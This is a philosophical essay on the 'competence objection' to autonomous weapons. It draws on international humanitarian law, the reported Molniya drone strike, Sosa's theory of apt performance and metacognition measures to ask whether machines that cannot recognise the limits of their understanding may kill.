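# Knowing the limits of one's own competence as a condition of permissible lethal action

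## Background: deciding to kill under uncertainty, and machines that recognise targets

An autonomous weapon, once switched on, finds and attacks targets without a human choosing each one. Many objections to such weapons concern accountability, software failure or the indignity of death by machine. Some critics make a narrower objection about competence, arguing that whoever decides to kill must be able to recognise when a situation falls outside what they understand, and must then hold back. A program that assigns everything it detects to one of a fixed list of classes cannot recognise such situations, so in their view nobody may leave the decision to it.

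### What a decision to attack has to settle

International humanitarian law (IHL) governs how the parties to an armed conflict may fight. *Warfare* (2026), a reference entry on autonomous weapons, names necessity, distinction and proportionality as the IHL principles most relevant to these weapons. Each principle corresponds to a question someone must answer before an attack.

- Is this a lawful target? Distinction requires attackers to tell combatants and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, and to aim only at combatants and military objects. A soldier who has surrendered, or whom wounds have put out of the fight, is no longer a lawful target.
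- Who else is at risk? Proportionality forbids an attack if the harm it can be expected to do to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage.
- Is force still called for? Necessity allows only the force that a legitimate military purpose requires, and such a purpose can lapse within minutes.

The answers depend on different kinds of evidence. Shape alone is strong evidence that an object is a tank, but it is much weaker evidence that a person is a soldier, since a man carrying a rifle may also be a policeman or a farmer. To learn who else is at risk, the attacker has to look at the target's surroundings, such as the house behind it and the road beside it. Whether force is still called for often depends on what people are doing and why, which a single image seldom shows. *Warfare* says that a lawful autonomous weapon would likewise have to understand context well enough to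 judge the appropriate use of force, as well as tell appropriate targets from inappropriate ones. Whether any machine can do so now, or will later, remains controversial.

### Permissible given the facts, permissible given the evidence

People who attack in war rarely know all of this for certain, so moral philosophers distinguish two senses of "permissible". An act is permissible in the fact-relative sense if it would be permissible for someone who knew every relevant fact. It is permissible in the evidence-relative sense if it is permissible given what the agent's evidence supports, even if that evidence is misleading.

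An attack can be wrong given the facts but permissible given the attacker's evidence, or the reverse. Suppose a gunner fires on a lorry that left an ammunition depot in a military convoy, and the lorry turns out to hold refugees whom the driver picked up on the way. The attack was wrong given the facts, but it may well have been permissible given the gunner's evidence. Now suppose another gunner shells a farmhouse at random and happens to destroy an enemy command post. The shell hit a lawful target, but the attack was impermissible given the evidence, because the gunner had no reason to think that anyone but a farmer was inside.

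How strong the evidence must be depends on what a mistake would cost. A toy calculation brings this out. Let p be the probability, on the agent's evidence, that the target is lawful. Let G be the good that a strike does if the target is lawful, and H the harm that it does if the target is not. The expected good exceeds the expected harm only if

pG > (1 − p)H, which is the same as p > H / (G + H).

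p has to exceed 0.9 if the harm of a mistaken strike is nine times the good of a correct one, and 0.99 if it is ninety-nine times. Many philosophers refuse to trade civilian deaths against military gains in this way, and for them the inequality gives at most a minimum for p. It still shows why no single level of confidence suits every attack.

The calculation also leaves out the option of waiting, which soldiers usually have. An agent who could resolve a doubt by watching for another thirty seconds, at little risk, but fires anyway has acted badly even if p was high. The decision to fire should be judged by the evidence the agent could easily have obtained as well as the evidence they had.

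The competence objection is evidence-relative. In fact-relative terms, a strike that hits a real tank by luck is not wrong. The critics object to how the decision was made, and in particular question whether any person or system involved could have detected that the evidence supported no verdict.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

*Warfare* sorts weapons by the human's place in the decision "loop". An in-the-loop weapon, such as a pistol, does nothing until a person acts. An on-the-loop weapon does part of the work while a person can still intervene. For example, a self-aiming rifle may choose when to fire, but only at a target that a human has selected. An out-of-the-loop weapon selects and engages targets by itself after activation. *Warfare* puts a sentry gun that fires at any moving object in an area in this last class, even though a commander can turn it off, because the gun both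 selects and engages targets. It adds that the difference from on-the-loop weapons is one of degree. Similarly, humans may supervise the US Navy's Phalanx gun and Israel's Iron Dome but can hardly keep pace with them.

Diplomats have worked on their own definition in the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE LAWS), which meets under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The draft definition in the *Rolling Text* (CCW GGE LAWS, 2025) covers a combination of weapons and other technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon can still meet the definition if a human set the parameters of its targets, or if someone can use it without killing anyone.

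The clause on parameters matters for any weapon with a target list. According to a transcript published by the United Nations, the chair explained in a 2026 session of the group that a human may give a system a category or class of targets, and the system still counts as autonomous if it determines for itself which objects within the class to engage. A drone that is ordered to destroy tanks and that itself determines which objects are tanks is therefore an autonomous weapon.

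The wording was still changing that year. In another United Nations transcript, Israel's delegate welcomed the addition of the words "with lethal force" and was still considering a new phrase about components that operate together. In August, the International Committee of the Red Cross urged states in a working paper (ICRC, 2026) to keep the characterisation in the draft report and said it "must not be weakened or reduced in scope".

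All these definitions concern what a weapon does, regardless of how it does it. The sentry gun needs no list of classes beyond "moving object", and Iron Dome relies on radar tracks, which include an object's direction and speed. The technical half of the competence objection applies only to weapons that choose targets with a trained classifier that has a fixed list of answers.

No treaty yet specifies what such a weapon must be able to do. In March, bdnews24 (2026) noted that states agree that IHL applies, but that there are almost no binding rules specific to these systems. The draft then under discussion called for "context appropriate human judgment and control". CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that a CCW review conference ended in November with a diluted agreement that left open whether any future measures will be legally binding. Reporting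 from Geneva in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) wrote that Russia had refused to accept the word "negotiate", and that states undertook to "elaborate" an instrument instead.

### From sensor data to a strike

A target recogniser is a program that takes in sensor data and outputs a label. One of the oldest families works on images from synthetic aperture radar, which can observe the ground in nearly all weather and light. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition*, trace the classical design to the Lincoln Laboratory, an American research centre, which proposed it in 1993. It has three stages. Prescreening quickly scans a large scene and discards regions that plainly contain no target. Discrimination examines the remaining regions more closely to remove false alarms caused by natural clutter. Classification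 then extracts features from each surviving region, such as the pattern of points that scatter the radar beam, and uses them to assign the object to a category or even a model, for instance to tell a Boeing 737 from an Airbus A330.

In a modern classifier the last stage usually comes down to a few lines of arithmetic. Engineers train the program on labelled examples of each class. Given a new image, it computes one raw score per class, and a standard formula called softmax turns the raw scores into shares. With three classes and raw scores z₁, z₂ and z₃, the share of class i is

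pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + exp(z₃)).

A recogniser for tanks, armoured carriers and rocket launchers might give an image raw scores of 4, 2 and 1. The shares are then about 0.84 for "tank", 0.11 for "armoured carrier" and 0.04 for "rocket launcher". Apart from rounding, the shares always add up to 1.

Zhou and colleagues describe recognition for many purposes, including shipping and fisheries. A weapon adds a rule that connects the label to an action. In the simplest version, the designers fix a threshold, and the weapon strikes if the largest share reaches it. The image above leads to a strike at a threshold of 0.8 but not at 0.9. Raising the threshold reduces mistaken strikes but causes the weapon to miss more real targets.

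Moral weighing can enter the machine only through the threshold. If the share for "tank" were the true probability that the object is a tank, a designer could work out how bad a mistaken strike would be and use the inequality given earlier to set the threshold. Even then, the share would concern only the object's identity. On inputs unlike the training data, the shares can be badly misleading as probabilities, and the threshold then no longer gives the protection its designers intended.

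Specialists know that recognisers have trouble outside familiar conditions. Zhou and colleagues say a good system should generalise to new categories of target and unseen imaging conditions, and stay stable when a target changes pose, when something hides part of it or when an enemy jams the sensor. These goals are harder to meet because the whole computation has to fit within the memory and power that an aircraft or satellite can carry. They also judge that deployment in real operations remains challenging.

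### How far weapons in the field select their own targets

In most attack drones that have used machine vision in combat so far, an operator picks the target and the software locks on to it for the last stretch of the flight. This was the only use of machine vision that had reached a large scale by August 2026, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation.

On 6 July 2026 Russian drones attacked a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men, aged 41 and 48. Ukrainian drone experts, military officials and forensic investigators concluded that the drone that killed them had chosen its final target by itself. It flew in a group of about six Molniya drones, none of which transmitted radio signals. The drones carried cameras and Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers, which cost a few hundred dollars each, but had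 no antennas for contact with an operator. The memory of the computer in the drone that struck was not encrypted, so the experts could see the terrain images that the drone used for navigation and, they said, code that showed what kinds of target its makers had trained it to attack.

The missing antennas are good evidence that nobody steered the drone or approved its final aim. The account of what it was looking for is less certain because it comes only from one party to the war. The newspaper's reporters saw and photographed the wreckage of two similar drones, but its article does not show the wreckage of the drone used in the fatal attack.

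The "fully autonomous" drone also makes a narrower choice here than the phrase suggests. As the investigators reconstruct it, an operator programs the drone to fly to a particular place, such as a petrol station, and on approach the drone picks out an object it has learned to recognise, such as a propane tank. Meduza's account of this sequence includes no check on who is standing near the tank.

It is harder to say how common such drones are. Three days before the strike, Zakharchenko (2026) reported in *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia* that Russia had begun to deploy the autonomous Molniya on a mass scale in the region. Meduza, by contrast, describes tests there since May and experiments on both sides. Large waves of drones over one region could fit either description. The hardware is no great obstacle. Nvidia's minicomputer is not on sale in Russia, but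 buyers can find it on resale markets, as Ruberry (2026) pointed out in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*.

Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said the country has been testing systems that select their own targets in Russian-annexed Crimea, and Meduza knew of no reported deaths from those attacks. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) relays a report, made public on 10 June and treated by the journal as unconfirmed, that drones Ukrainian forces tested near the town of Chasiv Yar around mid-2024 killed Russian soldiers without human oversight.

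### The armoured harvester and the tank with the wounded

Two imagined cases illustrate the competence objection. Both involve the same drone, which patrols farmland near a front line. Its designers trained its recogniser on tanks, armoured carriers and rocket launchers, and set the drone to strike when the largest share the recogniser assigns to any of these classes reaches 0.8.

In one case, a farmer has welded steel plates over the cab and engine of a combine harvester to protect it against mines and shell splinters. The drone's camera picks up a large, angular metal object crawling across an open field. The object passes the early stages of recognition because it is plainly not a rock or tree. The classifier then returns 0.87 for "tank", 0.08 for "armoured carrier" and 0.05 for "rocket launcher", and the drone strikes. The harvester is an unlisted object, meaning that it belongs to none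 of the classes on which the designers trained the recogniser, so every answer the program could give was wrong. The strike was plainly impermissible given the facts. Whether it was permissible given the evidence depends on whether the drone's evidence counts or that of the people who sent it.

In the other case, the classifier gives a tank a share of 0.97 for "tank". The tank has stopped at the edge of a shelled village, where its crew are lifting wounded villagers on to the deck behind the turret. The label is correct, and the strike follows just as surely. This is an unfamiliar situation, meaning one whose moral meaning the agent does not grasp, even if it labels every object in it correctly. An enemy tank is ordinarily a lawful target, but this one has civilians on its deck and its crew are rescuing them. A human commander might hold fire, wait until the tank has unloaded or call someone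 more senior, and experienced officers could disagree about which was right.

Adding a fourth class for farm machinery, with enough armoured harvesters among its training images, might well prevent the first strike, but it would not protect the villagers. Even a much longer list of classes, including "civilian" and "stretcher", would only supply more correct labels, and a person or machine would still have to work out what those labels mean in combination.

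## What it means to know the limits of one's competence

The drone in the two farmland cases was good at one task, telling tanks, armoured carriers and rocket launchers apart. The ability to get a task right is first-order competence. Second-order competence is the ability to judge whether one's first-order competence covers the case at hand. A driver may handle her car well on dry roads and still be bad at noticing when ice has made a road too difficult for her. The critics' central claim, the competence condition, is that lethal action is permissible only if the decision-maker has adequate second-order competence and holds back in cases beyond its first-order competence.

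### The hunter who must choose her shots

Ernest Sosa, a philosopher of knowledge at Rutgers University, used the example of an archer to work out how the two competences are related. In *Knowing full well*, Sosa (2008) grades any attempt that has an aim in three ways. A shot is accurate if it hits the target, adroit if it shows the archer's skill, and apt if it hits because of that skill. If one gust blows a well-aimed arrow off course and another blows it back into the bull's-eye, the shot is accurate and adroit but not apt, because it hit thanks to the second gust.

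Sosa's hunter, Diana, can choose whether to shoot, unlike an archer in a competition, who must shoot when her turn comes. Diana therefore needs skill in picking shots as well as in hitting targets: the target must be worth hitting and the risk of a miss acceptable. Sosa calls a shot meta-apt if it takes an appropriate risk because of this skill in picking shots. A meta-apt shot can still miss. Diana may also shoot in a storm when she is almost too drunk to aim. If the wind happens to drop and her marksmanship carries the arrow to the target, the shot is apt, although she should never have taken it. Sosa reserves the highest grade, fully apt, for a shot that is apt because the archer judged the risk well.

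That "because" requirement excludes some well-judged shots. In *De Minimis Normativism*, Carter describes a basketball player who judges, correctly and on good grounds, that he is still fresh enough to make a shot, but then flips a coin to decide whether to take it. He shoots and scores, but the shot is not fully apt because his judgement played no part in the decision. The same is true of a commander who receives reliable warnings about targets but fires on schedule regardless.

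Sosa also counts deliberate holding back as a performance, one whose aim is to avoid failure. A hunter who lets a shot go that she plainly should have taken has achieved that aim, but she may have done so out of cowardice. He treats belief in the same way. Someone facing a question can answer it or suspend judgement, and needs a skill like Diana's to tell when the evidence is too weak for an answer. (Some classifiers can decline to answer too, though it is debatable whether they thereby suspend judgement.)

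These grades measure how competently someone shoots, not whether the shot is permissible. Sosa says that a murderer's shot may be excellent, and a sniper who knows to the metre how far he can shoot accurately can make a fully apt shot at a surrendering man. The critics can use the scheme only if they apply it to the different task of attacking permissible targets and nothing else.

### What someone about to kill may take for granted

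Nobody can check everything that might spoil a shot. Carter gives the example of the basketball player Stephen Curry practising free throws at midnight. Outside, a beaver has gnawed through most of a utility pole. If it bites next on the left, the pole will bring down the power lines and the gymnasium will go dark. It bites on the right, the lights stay on, and Curry scores. In another version there is no beaver, but Curry is so tired that, without knowing it, he is only just within the limit at which he can shoot reliably. Both shots could easily have failed, but Sosa's theory counts the first as fully apt and the second as merely apt.

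Sosa holds that competence requires skill, being in good shape and a suitable situation. A background condition is anything that must hold for those three to be in place, such as the absence of an earthquake. Sosa (2019), in *Reflection and Security*, introduced the idea that performers may rely on default assumptions, and he applies it to background conditions. Unless something indicates trouble, an athlete need not think about earthquakes or power cuts, but he does have to keep track of how tired he is and how far away the basket is.

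Carter accepts both verdicts but disputes Sosa's explanation of them. Some conditions are both background conditions and part of being in shape. Normal air pressure is a background condition because athletes cannot breathe without it, but a drop in pressure also stiffens the joints, which affects an athlete's shape as tiredness does. Normal blood sugar is likewise a background condition for alertness at chess, yet professionals monitor theirs during games that can last six hours. Sosa has no rule for deciding which classification takes precedence. He could reply that athletes need to heed only what concerns them as athletes, but that reply fails for people trying to find out the truth, because in principle everything concerns them as inquirers.

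Carter's proposal starts from the rules that people in a practice keep following because they achieve something of value by doing so. A player must heed a risk of failing if that failure would involve breaking such a rule, for instance "don't shoot when too tired". He may ignore the risk if the practice's ordinary checks could not easily have made him safer. If an anaesthetic gas leaks from a hole in the court and nearly makes him too tired to shoot, he has done nothing wrong by failing to notice it, because no sensible player would carry a gas monitor.

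In his review of Sosa's 2021 book *Epistemic Explanations*, Greco doubts that default assumptions explain anything new. Philosophers of Sosa's school had always allowed that people can know things without knowing that every background condition holds, and Greco sees no clear gain in adding that they must assume that these conditions hold. His objection makes little difference to lethal decisions, where the issue is which conditions an attacker may leave unchecked, whether or not we describe the attacker as assuming that they hold.

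Carter's proposal bears on them more directly, but it needs a change. An army that values speed might make a habit of hasty checks, and dangers to civilians that only a slower check would catch could then count as negligible. Mistaken strikes often kill people who had no say in how the army works, while basketball players who lose a point through carelessness at least agreed to play. For killing, whether a danger counts as negligible should therefore depend on how much harm a mistake would do, how likely it is in that place and how easily the attacker could have checked, whatever the habits of the service.

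By that standard, a gunner may assume that the factory labelled his shells correctly and that a sight which passed inspection this morning still works, but not that he is alert after thirty hours without sleep. Stress may also impair his judgement of his own state as well as his aim. He also may not assume that every large metal object is military on farmland where people still live. The drone's designers did assume this when they gave it only three classes for the objects it detects, all of them weapons. An armoured harvester may be unusual, but farm machinery in a field is much easier to foresee than a beaver at a utility pole.

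What others have told an attacker also affects what he may take for granted. Carter imagines two people looking at a red surface after a warning that pranksters with coloured lights are about. One searches carefully for a prankster and the other only glances around. Both miss a well-hidden one, and both happen to be right about the colour. Carter holds that neither belief is fully apt, but that only the careful person is free of blame. The gunner who fired on the lorry full of refugees had good reason to think it was military. If he had heard that army drivers on that road were picking up refugees, he would have had to look again carefully to avoid blame.

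Sometimes a condition holds only by luck. Greco recounts Sosa's case of Simone, an ace fighter pilot whose trainers often put her in a simulator without her knowledge. When she flies a real mission, Sosa argues, she knows full well that it is real but lacks the more demanding grade of knowledge he calls secure, because she could so easily have been in the simulator. Her possible mistake, taking an exercise for a real mission, is harmless. A pilot who might take a real mission for an exercise could kill people by relying on a similar assumption.

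### Accuracy, calibration and knowing which answers are wrong

An observer can correctly identify 99 vehicles out of 100 and have no idea which one she got wrong. Her accuracy measures only her first-order competence. Second-order competence also differs from calibration, which is the agreement between average confidence and average accuracy.

Suppose an observer classifies 100 vehicles, gets 83 right, and reports 83% confidence every time. She is perfectly calibrated and knows how often she errs, which is useful, but she doesn't know which 17 answers are wrong. Because her confidence is the same for every vehicle, no confidence threshold can reduce the share of mistakes among her strikes. If her orders are to fire at 80% confidence or more, she fires at all 100 vehicles, and if the threshold is 90%, she fires at none.

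The observer lacks confidence sensitivity, which is how well a person's confidence separates their correct answers from their mistakes, case by case. *How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) reviews ways of measuring it. A common score is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen mistake, with a tie counting as half. A perfect score is 1. All the observer's pairs are ties, so she scores 0.5, which is chance.

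Confidence can also be badly calibrated but perfectly sensitive. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) gives the example of a person who reports 100% confidence when right and 99% when wrong. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) gives a milder example, a model that reports 95% when right and 60% when wrong. The table applies these patterns to three observers who each get 83 of 100 vehicles right. The last column shows how many mistakes remain, on average, if each observer withdraws her 17 least confident answers, choosing at random among ties.

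| Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | Average confidence | AUROC | Mistakes among the 83 answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 83% | 83% | 83% | 0.5 | about 14 |
| 95% | 60% | about 89% | 1 | 0 |
| 100% | 99% | about 99.8% | 1 | 0 |

The overconfident observer in the bottom row is far more useful than the calibrated one at the top. Once her commander learns that "99%" from her means "wrong", he can use her reports. The calibrated observer always says 83%, so he cannot tell which of her reports are wrong. Similarly, according to *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), engineers can often repair a model's calibration afterwards by rescaling its confidence, but they typically have to change the model or its training to improve its sensitivity.

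Real systems can also be well calibrated without being especially sensitive. *System Switch* (2026) reports tests of fast decision models on 600 questions about commands. Of the models that had no training for the task, the two best calibrated ranked only in the middle for sensitivity. The most sensitive model overall, Laya, was confident on the kinds of question it tended to get right and unsure on the kinds it tended to get wrong. Within a single kind of question, its confidence was little better than chance at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.52). A target recogniser could likewise score well on sensitivity by being more confident about vehicles in daylight than at night, even if its confidence did not help identify which daylight labels were wrong.

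AUROC scores also need careful interpretation because, as *The future of metacognition research* explains, they vary with how good someone is at the task itself, though not with whether their confidence is generally high or low. A gap between a novice's score and an expert's may therefore partly reflect the expert's greater skill at recognizing tanks.

*A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* argues that such a measure is better if it does not depend on people's general level of confidence, because they can choose to report low confidence throughout without any change in their ability. This independence also separates second-order competence from humility. A humble officer readily admits that she may be wrong and listens when a sergeant objects, but she may still be no better than an arrogant colleague at telling which of today's targets she has misread.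 Her humility makes her more willing to act on a warning but does not produce one. Asking people how well they monitor themselves is not a reliable way to measure this competence either, as *Survey measures of metacognitive monitoring are often false* argues.

Feeling doubt is also an unreliable guide to the limits of one's competence. In *Sosa on Knowledge, Judgment and Guessing*, Carter discusses Sosa's example of a patient who feels that she is guessing at the bottom line of an eye chart, yet gets every letter right year after year. Sosa points out that therapy might make her more confident without making her more competent. Carter also distinguishes people who are oblivious to their limits from people who are mistaken about them. The tired Curry is oblivious because he gives his limits no thought. In a further version of the hunting story, Diana has drunk a lot of wine and is shooting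 in twilight fog. She believes that she will probably miss, but she is mistaken about her limits, because she is still a good enough shot. An oblivious gunner, by contrast, may feel no doubt even when a shot is beyond his competence.

### Three kinds of not knowing

Testers usually calculate such scores from questions whose right answer is among the options. An agent can also fail in other ways, and the eye chart is a convenient example for telling them apart.

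On the bottom line of the eye chart, the patient cannot decide between E and F. She does not know which of the listed answers is right, but she can rule some out. Carter remarks that she is probably not wondering whether the letter is an I. The drone would be in a similar position if it assigned a distant vehicle 0.48 for "tank", 0.45 for "armoured carrier" and 0.07 for "rocket launcher". The largest share is below the threshold of 0.8, so the drone does not fire.

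If the optician includes the Cyrillic letter И, a patient who knows only the Latin alphabet may confidently read it as N. She does not know that the right answer is missing from the letters she is choosing between. The armoured harvester that was scored 0.87 for "tank" is the same kind of case.

People sometimes catch such errors from the surroundings. Henderson and Horgan (2013), in *Risk sensitive animal knowledge*, imagine a biologist who is about to identify a bird in an Appalachian forest as a pine grosbeak but holds back because a pine grosbeak would be very odd there. Her sense that something is off keeps her from answering too soon, even though it does not tell her what the bird is, and the bird might even be a stray grosbeak. In the same way, an observer who grew up on a farm might hold back after noticing that the supposed tank is moving up and down the field in parallel strips.

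Suppose the letters on the chart spell a warning in a language the patient does not speak. She reads every letter correctly but does not understand the warning. The case of the tank with the wounded on its deck is similar. The drone labels the tank correctly, so a confidence signal that perfectly tracked labelling errors should be high here, as the drone's 0.97 is. Even a perfect AUROC for labelling would therefore not protect the villagers.

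The drone is competent to label this tank, but not to decide whether one may attack it now. Second-order competence always concerns a particular task, so anyone who says that a weapon can recognise its limits has to specify the task. An officer who realises that she does not know whether to fire, and radios a superior, shows second-order competence when her first-order competence is no longer enough.

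### Thin and thick readings

Philosophers disagree about how much self-understanding an agent needs to know its limits. On the thin reading, the agent only has to refrain reliably from acting outside its competence. On the thick reading, it must also recognize that it does not understand, and why.

Henderson and Horgan make the best case for the thin reading. In later work Sosa held that reflective knowledge requires an apt belief that one's first belief is apt. Henderson and Horgan reply that training can build the same caution into perception. A skilled hunter allows for wind and poor light quickly and automatically, and may be thinking only of the deer. The biologist, too, can hold back from naming the bird without forming any belief about her own reliability. They add that a belief formed with no sensitivity to signs of risk is not knowledge of any kind. Relatedly, Greco doubts that people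 typically aim at well-founded judgement as well as truth when they come to know something. Sosa's original paper also leaves room for the thin reading, since it allows an agent's assessment of risk to be implicit.

The thin reading seems right as a description of ordinary skill. But the trained caution it relies on comes from experience, and may be missing in situations unlike any the agent has experienced. An officer who can say "I can't tell whether those people on the deck are wounded or are soldiers riding into battle" knows what to look for during the next thirty seconds and what to ask over the radio. An agent with only the trained caution has stopped, which may be enough to save the villagers, but it hasn't identified what it needs to find out.

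Three imagined shooters serve as test cases for the two readings. The first, a confident novice, has had a week's training and is sure of every identification he makes, even of objects he has never seen before. He fails on both readings, but he will still have a perfect record if he meets only plain, isolated tanks in his first month.

Suppose a marksman fires at whatever appears in his sight, and by luck every target so far has been lawful and well within his skill. He has never fired outside his competence, but he fails on both readings, even the thin one, as the novice does. This is because "reliably" also covers what he would have done in cases that could easily have come up, and he would have fired in those too. So a record of correct strikes, however long, cannot by itself show that a soldier or a weapon holds back when it should. Testers have to present cases outside the soldier's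 or weapon's competence and check whether it holds back.

The expert who recognises vehicles superbly but never fires is harder to classify. Taken literally, the thin reading is satisfied by her, but also by a drone that is switched off. Whether she has second-order competence depends on why she declines. She may know exactly which cases exceed her ability but be too afraid to fire even in the clearest ones. She then has second-order competence, even on the thick reading, but doesn't use it when a shot is sound. Alternatively, she may refuse every shot because she cannot tell clear cases from doubtful ones. She then has no second-order competence, because she treats all cases alike, as the observer with the constant 83% did.

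The thin reading is therefore incomplete, because holding back is a sign of second-order competence only in an agent that would act in cases within its competence if nothing else stopped it. Neither expert violates the competence condition, since it only forbids certain killings and never requires anyone to kill. If their comrades die because neither expert fired, the complaint against them has to rest on a duty to protect.

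## Why killing might require knowing one's limits

Set out in steps, the competence objection runs as follows.

1. Lethal action is permissible only if the one who decides on it can recognise when the situation is outside what it understands, and then holds back.
2. In an autonomous weapon, the machine is the one who decides.
3. A closed-world classifier cannot recognise when a situation is outside what it understands.
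4. Autonomous weapons rely on closed-world classifiers.
5. So the lethal decisions of autonomous weapons are impermissible.

A closed-world classifier is a program, like the drone's recogniser, that assigns every input to one of a fixed list of classes, even when the input belongs to none of them. The conclusion follows if the premises are true and "the one who decides" means the same thing in premises 1 and 2. Premise 1 is the competence condition and the only premise about what morality requires. If it is false, a weapon that cannot detect the limits of its own competence could still kill permissibly.

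Premise 1 is also demanding. Almost anyone would agree that something went wrong when the drone struck the harvester, but the conclusion is that every lethal decision such a drone makes is impermissible, including a correct strike on a lone tank in a desert. Premise 1 must therefore make second-order competence a qualification for killing at all, much as a licence is a qualification for driving even on an empty road. A weaker claim would be that an agent acts wrongly when it goes beyond its competence. Some of the grounds for premise 1 support only this weaker claim.

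### Taking on a task beyond one's skill

Roman lawyers had a maxim, *imperitia culpae adnumeratur*, meaning that lack of skill counts as fault. The jurist Gaius held that a mule driver is liable if he lacks the skill to hold his team and the mules trample another man's slave, even if he pulled on the reins as hard as he could. Gaius took the same view of a driver who is too weak. His reason, which comes close to the competence condition, was that nobody should take on a task if he knows, or ought to know, that his weakness will make it dangerous to others.

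A surgeon who attempts an operation beyond her training cannot excuse a mistake by showing that she did her best, because she was at fault for starting. German lawyers call this *Übernahmeverschulden*, fault in taking something on. Medical regulators such as Britain's General Medical Council place doctors under a standing duty to recognise the limits of their competence and work within them.

In the English case *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority*, a junior doctor on a unit for premature babies put a catheter into a vein instead of an artery, which made the baby's oxygen readings misleading. He asked a more senior doctor to check his work, and the senior doctor missed the mistake. The Court of Appeal judged the junior doctor by the standard of his post, with no allowance for inexperience, but found that he had met it by asking for help.

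This tradition can find people at fault even when they are oblivious to their limits. A gunner who lacks the competence for his post may not be able to tell at the time, but he can still be at fault for having accepted it. If the agent is incapable of fault, the blame falls on whoever gave it the task. Simpson and Müller argue in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2015) that it is negligent to hand children tools that take technical and moral competence to use, and that the adults are not excused if a child is nearly competent. They compare this to letting a learner drive a car alone. Although they defend autonomous weapons, Simpson and Müller accept that competence matters to who may be armed.

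Fault in undertaking supports the thin reading, on which an agent only has to hold back reliably outside its competence. The mule driver had to leave the reins to someone else, and he could have done so without understanding why mules bolt. It is less clear whether fault in undertaking also supports the demanding form of premise 1. A court awards damages only for harm, so a quack whose patient recovers has nothing to pay. Licensing rules forbid him to operate even when the operation would go well, but they do so because nobody can tell in advance which of his operations will. The law also lets beginners practise under supervision, so the competence that makes the work safe may be the supervisor's.

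### Doubt, verification and calling off an attack

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 law-of-war treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, contains three relevant rules for attackers who are unsure.

- Under Article 50(1), attackers must treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt.
- Article 52(3) extends the presumption to objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses and schools. In case of doubt, attackers must presume that nobody is using them for military action.
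- Article 57 obliges those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. An attack must stop if it becomes apparent that the target is not military, or that the expected harm to civilians would be excessive.

The two presumptions apply only when there is doubt. Nothing in the drone's processing corresponded to doubt about the harvester, since the share for "tank" was above the threshold for a strike. Article 52(3) covers a harvester, but an attacker can apply it only after suspecting that the target might be one. The confident novice is sure of every identification he makes, so he could memorise both articles and never see a reason to apply them.

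How much doubt should stop an attack is disputed. Adil Haque, a legal scholar, compares the main answers in Just Security's *Ambiguity in the Conduct of Hostilities*. The Netherlands gives a person the benefit of any uncertainty. For France and the United Kingdom, only substantial doubt counts, and it does not override a commander's duty to protect his troops. The ICRC lets the amount vary with the military value of the target and the harm a mistake would do. Many leading military lawyers ask whether the doubt would make a reasonable attacker hold back. An advantage of this test is that a court can find there was doubt even if the attacker felt none. An attacker who wants to comply still has to notice what a reasonable person would have noticed, which requires second-order competence.

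The United States has not joined the Protocol, and when Haque wrote in 2018, the Defense Department denied in its manual that customary law contained any presumption of civilian status. The department revised the manual in 2023 and now tells commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives.

The duty to verify supports the critics more strongly, because it binds even attackers who have no doubts. Haque illustrates it with a September 2015 air strike in which the American-led coalition against the Islamic State bombed two houses in Mosul and killed four members of the Razzo family. Drones had filmed the houses for a total of 95 minutes over three days, recording unarmed men opening and closing a gate. Analysts read this as "access control". They saw no weapons but did not find that surprising, since fighters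 hide their weapons at a headquarters. The footage was as consistent with an ordinary household as with a headquarters.

Haque argues that evidence of this kind brings an attacker no closer to verification. The attacker must look for evidence that is inconsistent with the target being civilian, and the rule is meant to dispel false confidence. (The coalition concluded that the strike was lawful. Haque disagrees, though he grants that the published report omits parts of the legal review.) On his interpretation, the law requires more than a disposition to stop when something feels odd. An attacker must also work out what the houses would look like if a family lived there, and whether the footage could have shown the difference. This moves towards the thick reading, on which the agent grasps both that it does not understand and why.

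In *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, Jensen (2020) argues that Article 57 prescribes an analysis but does not specify that a human mind must carry it out, so a machine might one day do it as well as a person or better. He quotes the ICRC's opposing view that the combatants who plan and carry out attacks must make these judgements in context. Jensen's argument is a good one against the claim that the text alone requires human understanding. It does not affect the thin reading, because the analysis that Article 57 prescribes must be able to return "not verified" as well as "tank", "armoured carrier" or "rocket launcher".

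None of these rules helps much with the tank that carried wounded villagers. Articles 50 and 52 contain presumptions about what a person or thing is, but the Protocol has none for an attacker who knows what he is looking at and is unsure whether the harm would be excessive.

### Killing on a probability

Lazar (2017) argues in *Risky Killing* that a killer wrongs a victim more if the killer ran a greater risk of killing someone innocent. He imagines Allie, a demolition worker about to blow up a building. In one version, there are no sounds from inside, and she puts the probability that somebody is there at 0.01. In another, she hears a voice that might be a television and puts the probability at 0.8. In both versions she goes ahead and kills Bruce, who was trapped inside.

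Lazar gives two reasons for thinking that Allie wrongs Bruce more if she heard the voice. The first is that she shows him more disrespect. If she goes ahead with the demolition at a 0.8 probability of killing an innocent person, she values a life at no more than 1.25 times the profit, whereas going ahead at 0.01 is compatible with valuing it at up to a hundred times the profit. The second is that she leaves him less secure. She shows that she would have pressed the plunger at any probability up to 0.8, so his survival depends far more on luck. Lazar extends the argument to mistaken identity. If Allie kills a man because she mistook his camera for a sniper's rifle, she wrongs him more if she only saw him dimly than if a telescope and a radio report had made her 99% sure he was a sniper.

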